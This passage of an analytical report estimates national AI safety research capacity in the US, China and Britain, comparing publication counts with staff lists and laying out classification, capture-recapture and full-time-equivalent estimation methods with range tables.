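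Members of both communities might also reject a single number. Roytburg and Miller describe critics of safety research who think that attention to future catastrophes draws money away from work on present harms, and engineers who think that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. It's better to publish the two counts separately, with the overlap in its own row. Roytburg and Miller's data would give 9,634 authors who used only safety terms, 7,264 who used only ethics terms and 3,792 who used both. Readers who want the total of 20,690 can add the three counts, which they couldn't recover from the total alone.

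### A protocol for classifying safety papers

1. Write the definition before counting anything, and decide each kind of borderline paper in advance: image robustness, explanations of small models, bias in chatbots, privacy, and AI policy.

2. Ask two people to label the same 300 papers separately, half of them flagged by the classifier, with authors and institutions hidden. Publish their percentage agreement and kappa. If kappa is below about 0.6, revise the definition and repeat the exercise on new papers.

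3. For each country, draw 200 flagged papers at random to measure precision, and 300 unflagged ones to measure recall. Since missed papers are rare, take most of the 300 from the near misses, such as papers that contain a safety term or received a middling score, and give every paper a weight that reflects its chance of selection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, similarly oversampled the records on which its model was least certain.

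4. Correct each country's count with its own precision and recall, and show an interval. If a country has too few papers to check, publish its raw count and label it as uncorrected.

5. Report every country under both the broad and the narrow definition, with ethics in a separate column. Include the date of the data, the version of the model and the list of paper identifiers, so that other people can repeat the count.

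The country checks for a US-China comparison cover 1,000 abstracts. If two people each spent two minutes on every abstract, they would need about 67 hours in total.

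## Estimating a country's safety research capacity

Two published sources rank China and Britain in opposite orders for the amount of AI safety research they do. ETO counts 6,772 safety articles from 2019–2024 with an author in China and 2,471 with an author in Britain, so China leads by 2.7 to 1. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) instead lists the organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimates the full-time equivalent staff (FTE) at each. Of about 600 FTE worldwide, 99 are at three organisations in London: the British government's AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30) and Apollo Research (19). Smaller British groups bring the country's total to roughly 130. The only Chinese entry is a group of 10 at Peking University, so Britain leads by about 13 to 1 on this list.

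### Why the two sources disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of safety. Under ETO's broad definition, the ten most prolific organisations include the Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles, and the ten most prolific companies include the car parts maker Robert Bosch, with 93. McAleese looked for teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and lists neither organisation.

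Language and personal contacts also affect these estimates. ETO leaves out articles with no English title or abstract, which lowers China's count. McAleese started from organisations that were already known, and thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, for data. Groups known in this circle are therefore much more likely to be on the list, which includes several one-person projects but not Tsinghua University, which has 588 safety articles in ETO's data.

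McAleese also gives each organisation a single number and no location. The British total is about 130 if it includes DeepMind's 30 FTE because the company is based in London, but falls to about 100 if an analyst assigns them to the US, where its parent is based. Some of the 30 probably work in California.

Part-time work also makes the sources' counts differ. A professor who spends a month a year on safety adds an article to ETO's count but usually nothing to McAleese's. Staff of the AI Security Institute can spend a year testing models without publishing an article, so ETO's count would miss them.

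McAleese's numbers are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and each group's output. Readers who knew the organisations corrected some of them. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, not 30, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 FTE, not 10. McAleese's 2025 figures for past years are higher than the 2022 ones, partly because McAleese now assumes that each organisation has had its present size since it was founded, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Another reader inferred from the increase that the list still misses many people and that its figures should be raised by 50–100%, but the new assumption weakens that inference.

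ETO's country order is also less settled than its precise counts suggest. Its top-cited articles are the 10% from each year with the most citations:

| Country | All safety articles | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| UK | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% |

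Germany has more articles than Britain but fewer top-cited ones. India has about as many articles as Britain but fewer than a third as many top-cited ones. The US lead over China is almost the same on both measures (1.75 and 1.79). The US advantage is clearer in average citations, at 48.1 per safety article against 35.5 for China, and 235.3 against 171.8 for top-cited articles. Part of the gap across all articles is probably due to the age of the articles, because China's output has grown much faster and newer articles have had less time to be cited.

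### A fall in the American share

ETO has released its safety counts three times, and the American share dropped by nine or ten points each time. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives the figures for 2017–2022, and its follow-up a year later gives those for 2018–2023.

| Years covered | All safety articles | US share | China share | US articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
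| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 12,000 | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 13,500 | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

The country counts in the first two rows are the published shares multiplied by the published totals.

The table shows the US share of safety research halving in two years, but the American count also fell by about 1,700 articles between the last two releases, which a change in research output can't explain. Both releases cover 2019 to 2023. The newer one drops 2018 and adds 2024, and ETO reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the added year almost certainly had more articles than the dropped one. Articles must therefore have disappeared from the American count for years that both releases cover.

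The loss can be estimated from the growth rate. Growth of 66% over five years is about 11% a year, which would have raised the American count from 13,500 to about 14,900. The published figure is 21% below that. By the same calculation, China's count is 8% lower than expected from its growth, and the world total is 6% lower.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) made three changes to the underlying corpus, according to its update notes. It removed Web of Science, a commercial database, which cut about 7% of publications, a loss it found to be fairly even across regions. It introduced its current matching program, which lowered some countries' counts. It also changed the model that sorts articles into academic fields, but this should not have affected the safety counts because ETO uses separate models for AI and its subfields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms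 that the 2019–2024 figures come from the revised corpus.

Losing Web of Science would account for the shortfalls of 6% and 8%. The American shortfall is about three times as large, and the new matching program is the most likely cause of the rest of it. The organisation rankings fit this explanation, because they changed faster than six-year totals do by themselves. In the 2018–2023 release, Google ranked first, and Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only organisation in the top ten from outside the US. In the next release, Google is seventh, Tsinghua is second, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had been outside the top ten, is third.

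The American lead over China shrank from 2.5:1 to 1.75:1 between these releases. Growth alone would have reduced it to about 2:1, so roughly 60% of the change comes from China catching up and the rest from revision. This split is rough because it assumes steady growth, and ETO noted an especially big jump in 2023. To measure a trend, an analyst should take every year's share from the current release.

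### From papers to full-time equivalents

Suppose an analyst has a checked list of one year's safety papers and their authors. The analyst assigns each author to a country, splitting the credit equally if the author has two. The analyst then looks up everything else each person published that year to find out how much of their work is on safety.

Lin, in London, published five papers in 2025, one of them on safety. She spends 80% of her working time on research, so she adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16 FTE. A doctoral student in Leeds published two papers, both on safety, and spends all their working time on research, so the student adds 1 FTE. The student's supervisor has 30 papers, three of them on safety, and spends half her time on research, so she adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 FTE. Britain has three safety researchers by headcount and 1.21 by FTE.

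The method's weakness is that it assumes every paper took the same amount of time. The supervisor probably spent far less time on her thirtieth paper than the student did on either of the two. Dividing each paper's weight by its number of authors before calculating the shares helps a little, because a nine-author paper then counts for less than a two-author one.

Published totals such as ETO's don't include author names, so an analyst using them can only estimate capacity by multiplying each country's fractional share of the papers by the average working time per paper, which nobody has measured well.

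Both methods leave out people who don't publish, and some who do. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they collected the company's research from its website. A count that relied on OpenAlex would miss all of Anthropic's safety staff, which McAleese estimates at 40 FTE, the second-largest entry on the list.

Government institutes need a separate search. McAleese gives the British institute 25 governance staff in addition to its 50 technical ones, but lists the other official bodies only among non-technical organisations: the European AI Office with 50 FTE, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation with 10 and the China AI Safety and Development Association with 10. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China calls the last of these its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, but its Chinese name describes a research network, so its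 member organisations probably do much of the work. State bodies with technical staff are easy to find in China. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a group that held its first meeting on 31 March, chaired by the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and two other state bodies. The number of people working on safety in each of these bodies is unknown.

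The staff who publish are already in the paper count, so the analyst has to match names before adding the two together.

### What organisation lists miss

The 2026 classification of papers at three machine-learning conferences, which used a narrow definition of safety, also compared the full text of that year's 954 safety papers with a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection in only 150 papers, or 16%, down from 5 out of 9 in 2019. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but including them would raise the share only to about 17%. More than four in five of the papers came from people whom a list like McAleese's would miss.

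Staff of safety organisations write 16% of the conference papers, but dividing McAleese's total of 604 FTE by that share would overestimate the world's safety FTE, at about 3,800. These staff put much of their work in reports and blog posts, so the 16% understates their share of the field. Most researchers outside these organisations also work on other subjects, so each counts as less than one FTE.

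Ecologists have a better tool, called capture–recapture, for counting fish they can't see. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. The share of marked fish in the second net estimates the share of all the fish that they caught the first time. With two lists of people, of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $m$ people on both, the estimate of the total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

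All the numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented. A list taken from papers has 300 names, a list taken from staff pages has 120, and 60 people are on both. Half of the people on the staff list are also on the paper list, so the paper list presumably includes half of the country's safety researchers. That gives a total of 300 × 120 ÷ 60, or 600, with a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 690. The two lists together contain only 360 different people.

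The method assumes that being on one list makes a person no more and no less likely to be on the other. For safety researchers that is false. Someone with friends in the field is more likely to work at a known organisation *and* to write papers that a classifier recognises as safety. Suppose a country has 200 such insiders and 800 outsiders:

| | Real total | On the paper list | On the staff list | On both |
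|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 200 | 100 | 120 | 60 |
| Outsiders | 800 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 160 | 64 |

The formula gives 180 × 160 ÷ 64, or 450, which is less than half the true total of 1,000. Insiders make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct figures of 200 insiders and 800 outsiders. But the estimate for outsiders depends on just four people who appear on both lists. If two had appeared on both, the estimate would be 1,600, and if six had, it would be 533.

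The formula can also overestimate. Suppose a country has 600 academics and 400 staff of closed laboratories. A list of authors includes half of the academics and 5% of the laboratory staff, while a list from company pages includes 5% of the academics and half of the laboratory staff. The lists have 320 and 230 names with only 25 in common, so the formula gives about 2,900 people instead of 1,000. Combining an English-language list with one compiled from Chinese university websites would probably cause the same error.

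Errors in matching names distort the estimate. If software fails to match 10 of the 64 people in the table who are on both lists, the estimate rises from 450 to 533. Merging two different people called Wei Zhang lowers the estimate.

An analyst applying the method to a country should use the same definition and date for both lists, split people into academics and others, and match the names by hand. If the two lists come from the same circle of people, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

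### Concordia AI's counts of Chinese research

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks papers about frontier models, is a better starting point for China than McAleese. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese safety papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. It also named 11 key research groups, each with a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three of the papers. The previous edition had named 13 groups. The number fell despite the rise in output because Concordia had made its criteria stricter.

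Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition on 14 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures as 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

These counts cover single months, and output varies from month to month. If papers arrive at random, the increase of 21 has a margin of error of about 19, so output very probably grew, though by how much is unclear. Conference deadlines bunch papers together, which widens the margin. The rise from 11 groups to 28 is even harder to interpret. If Concordia kept its threshold at three papers while output nearly quadrupled, many existing groups would have reached it without hiring anyone.

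Still, 28 groups is far more than the one on McAleese's list. If each had 10 FTE, McAleese's figure for the Peking University group, they would total 280 FTE.

### A range for three countries

The public figures are good enough for a rough range, provided readers can see which numbers are published and which are assumed. Under the narrow definition, each country's estimate is the staff of laboratories, institutes and safety organisations plus the research time of everyone else. Cells with three numbers give low, middle and high values.

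| Narrow definition | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTE) | 400 / 600 / 800 | 60 / 125 / 200 | 130 / 195 / 260 |
| Papers by everyone else, 2025 | 300 | 480 | 40 |
| FTE per paper | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 |
| Total FTE | 550 / 900 / 1,400 | 300 / 605 / 1,160 | 150 / 235 / 340 |

Grouping McAleese's entries by where each organisation is based gives roughly 400 full-time-equivalent staff in the US and 130 in Britain, with all of DeepMind's staff counted in Britain. These are the low estimates, and the middle and high estimates add 50% and 100% to allow for the undercount that McAleese's reader suggested.

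*Staff in China.* CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a safety community in China whose students often work at these companies, so they are probably well informed, but they are also raising money to address the shortage, which gives them an incentive to estimate low. The table assumes ten such companies, plus 10, 50 or 100 people in government bodies. There is no good evidence for the government figures.

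Ten leading conferences published 1,282 narrow safety papers in 2025. The table assumes that each country's share of these papers matches its share of first authors at NeurIPS that year, which was 31% for the US, 37% for China and 4% for Britain. It then subtracts the 16% of papers attributed to known organisations, taking them all from countries other than China because lists of known organisations hardly cover China. ETO finds Chinese authors less prominent in safety than in AI generally, so the estimate of 480 papers for China could be too high. On the other hand, Concordia's monthly figures, which include preprints, add up to between 430 and 680 a year.

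If six authors each work on a paper full-time for one, two or four months, the paper takes 0.5, 1 or 2 full-time-equivalent (FTE) years, respectively.

The broad definition starts from ETO's articles, which already cover most people who publish. It then adds half of the staff from the first table, assuming that the other half publish and so are mostly counted already.

| Broad definition | US | China | UK | Basis |
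|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 2,471 | ETO |
| Articles in 2024 | 2,500 | 2,130 | 590 | Assumes steady growth at ETO's rates |
| Corrected for classifier errors | 2,290 | 1,950 | 540 | Assumes equal error rates |
| Fractional credit per article | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Fractional articles | 1,600 | 1,460 | 270 | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Extra articles only in Chinese | none | 0 / 25% / 50% | none | Assumed |
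| FTE per article | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | Assumed |
| Staff who don't publish | 200 / 300 / 400 | 30 / 60 / 100 | 65 / 100 / 130 | Half of the staff above |
| Total FTE | 1,000 / 1,900 / 3,600 | 760 / 1,900 / 4,500 | 200 / 370 / 670 | |

At ICLR 2025, a country credit represented about 0.65 of a paper on average. Britain's figure in the table is lower because its researchers so often coauthor with people abroad. Strauss and colleagues found a similar drop, about two-fifths, when they divided papers among institutions.

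The low values combine every low assumption and the high values combine every high one, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end. These ranges are not confidence intervals, and the probability that they contain the true figure is unknown.

The ranges for Britain and China overlap a great deal, but this overstates the doubt about which country is ahead, because the largest uncertainty, how much work a paper takes, affects both estimates. If a paper takes two person-years in China, it probably doesn't take six months in Britain. With the middle staff figures, Britain overtakes China under the narrow definition only if an average paper takes less than two months of work from all its authors combined. Even with the high staff figure for Britain and the low one for China, the threshold is between five and six months. China therefore almost certainly has more safety research than Britain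 under the narrow definition, and McAleese's order is wrong. China is far ahead under the broad definition.

Britain has a large safety workforce relative to its AI research output. It had about a ninth as many first authors as China at NeurIPS 2025, but it has between 30% and 50% as many full-time-equivalent staff as China in narrow safety work. Most of Britain's safety staff are at one government institute and one company.

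America's lead over China is less secure. Under the narrow definition, with the middle staff figures, America leads unless a paper takes more than 2.6 person-years. With the low figure for American staff and the high one for Chinese staff, 1.1 person-years is enough to reverse the lead. Under the broad definition, the two countries tie at the middle values, but only because of the invented 25% adjustment for articles in Chinese. Without it, China would have about 1,500 FTE to America's 1,900.

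For China, uncertainty about time per paper accounts for most of the width of both ranges. A survey asking 50 authors in each country how many weeks they spent on their last safety paper would narrow the ranges more than further work on the classifier.

### What a headcount leaves out

Two countries with 600 safety FTE each could still differ a lot in what those people are able to do.

Limited computing power is one reason a headcount can overstate a country's safety research capacity. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) relays an argument from several people at China's main AI conference that American limits on chips leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. People who want the limits lifted have an interest in making this argument. The same report finds that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than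 research, which more chips wouldn't change. But the basic point is sound, since researchers can't get experimental results without enough computing power to run the experiments.

A country's safety research capacity also depends on access to the strongest models. Strauss and colleagues note that outside researchers seldom see the internals of commercial models or records of how people use them. It is much easier to study how a leading model deceives its users from inside the company that built it, which favours the US and, through DeepMind, Britain. Academics elsewhere depend on models whose developers release the weights, and many of the best of these now come from China.

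Experienced supervisors are also scarce. In the conference classification, DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them, because they often advise people at other institutions. If a few of these mentors left London, universities that had lost none of their own researchers would publish fewer safety papers.

Counting researchers by their main job misses fellows who cross borders for a few months at a time. MATS contributed to 48 of the conference safety papers, more than any other organisation, although McAleese counts only 20 full-time equivalents there. Fellows who then went elsewhere did most of the work. A country that hosts such a programme can draw on far more people than live there, but a change in its visa rules could end that access.

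EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that scarce philanthropy and few full-time posts limit the careers of independent safety researchers in China. No published figure measures how much money these researchers receive, but 120 papers in the conference classification acknowledge a single American funder, Open Philanthropy. If Corvino is right, China has people who could do safety research and would if somebody paid them. They are part of the country's capacity, but none of the estimates above include them. Companies may hire some of them. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department.

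AI systems now do some of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers all of its research, not only safety. If the people at a laboratory led the other 74% and supervision took no time, 600 FTE would do the work of about 810. In a country where AI led only 5%, the same 600 would do the work of about 630. Supervision takes time, so the real gap is smaller, but it would not show up in a headcount.

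AI tools also make it harder to estimate how many researchers a country has from how many papers it publishes. An estimate that allows one person-year per paper will overcount researchers by hundreds if AI has cut the time to six months, and the error will be largest in the countries that adopted the tools first. A survey of authors' hours would have to be repeated every year, perhaps more often.
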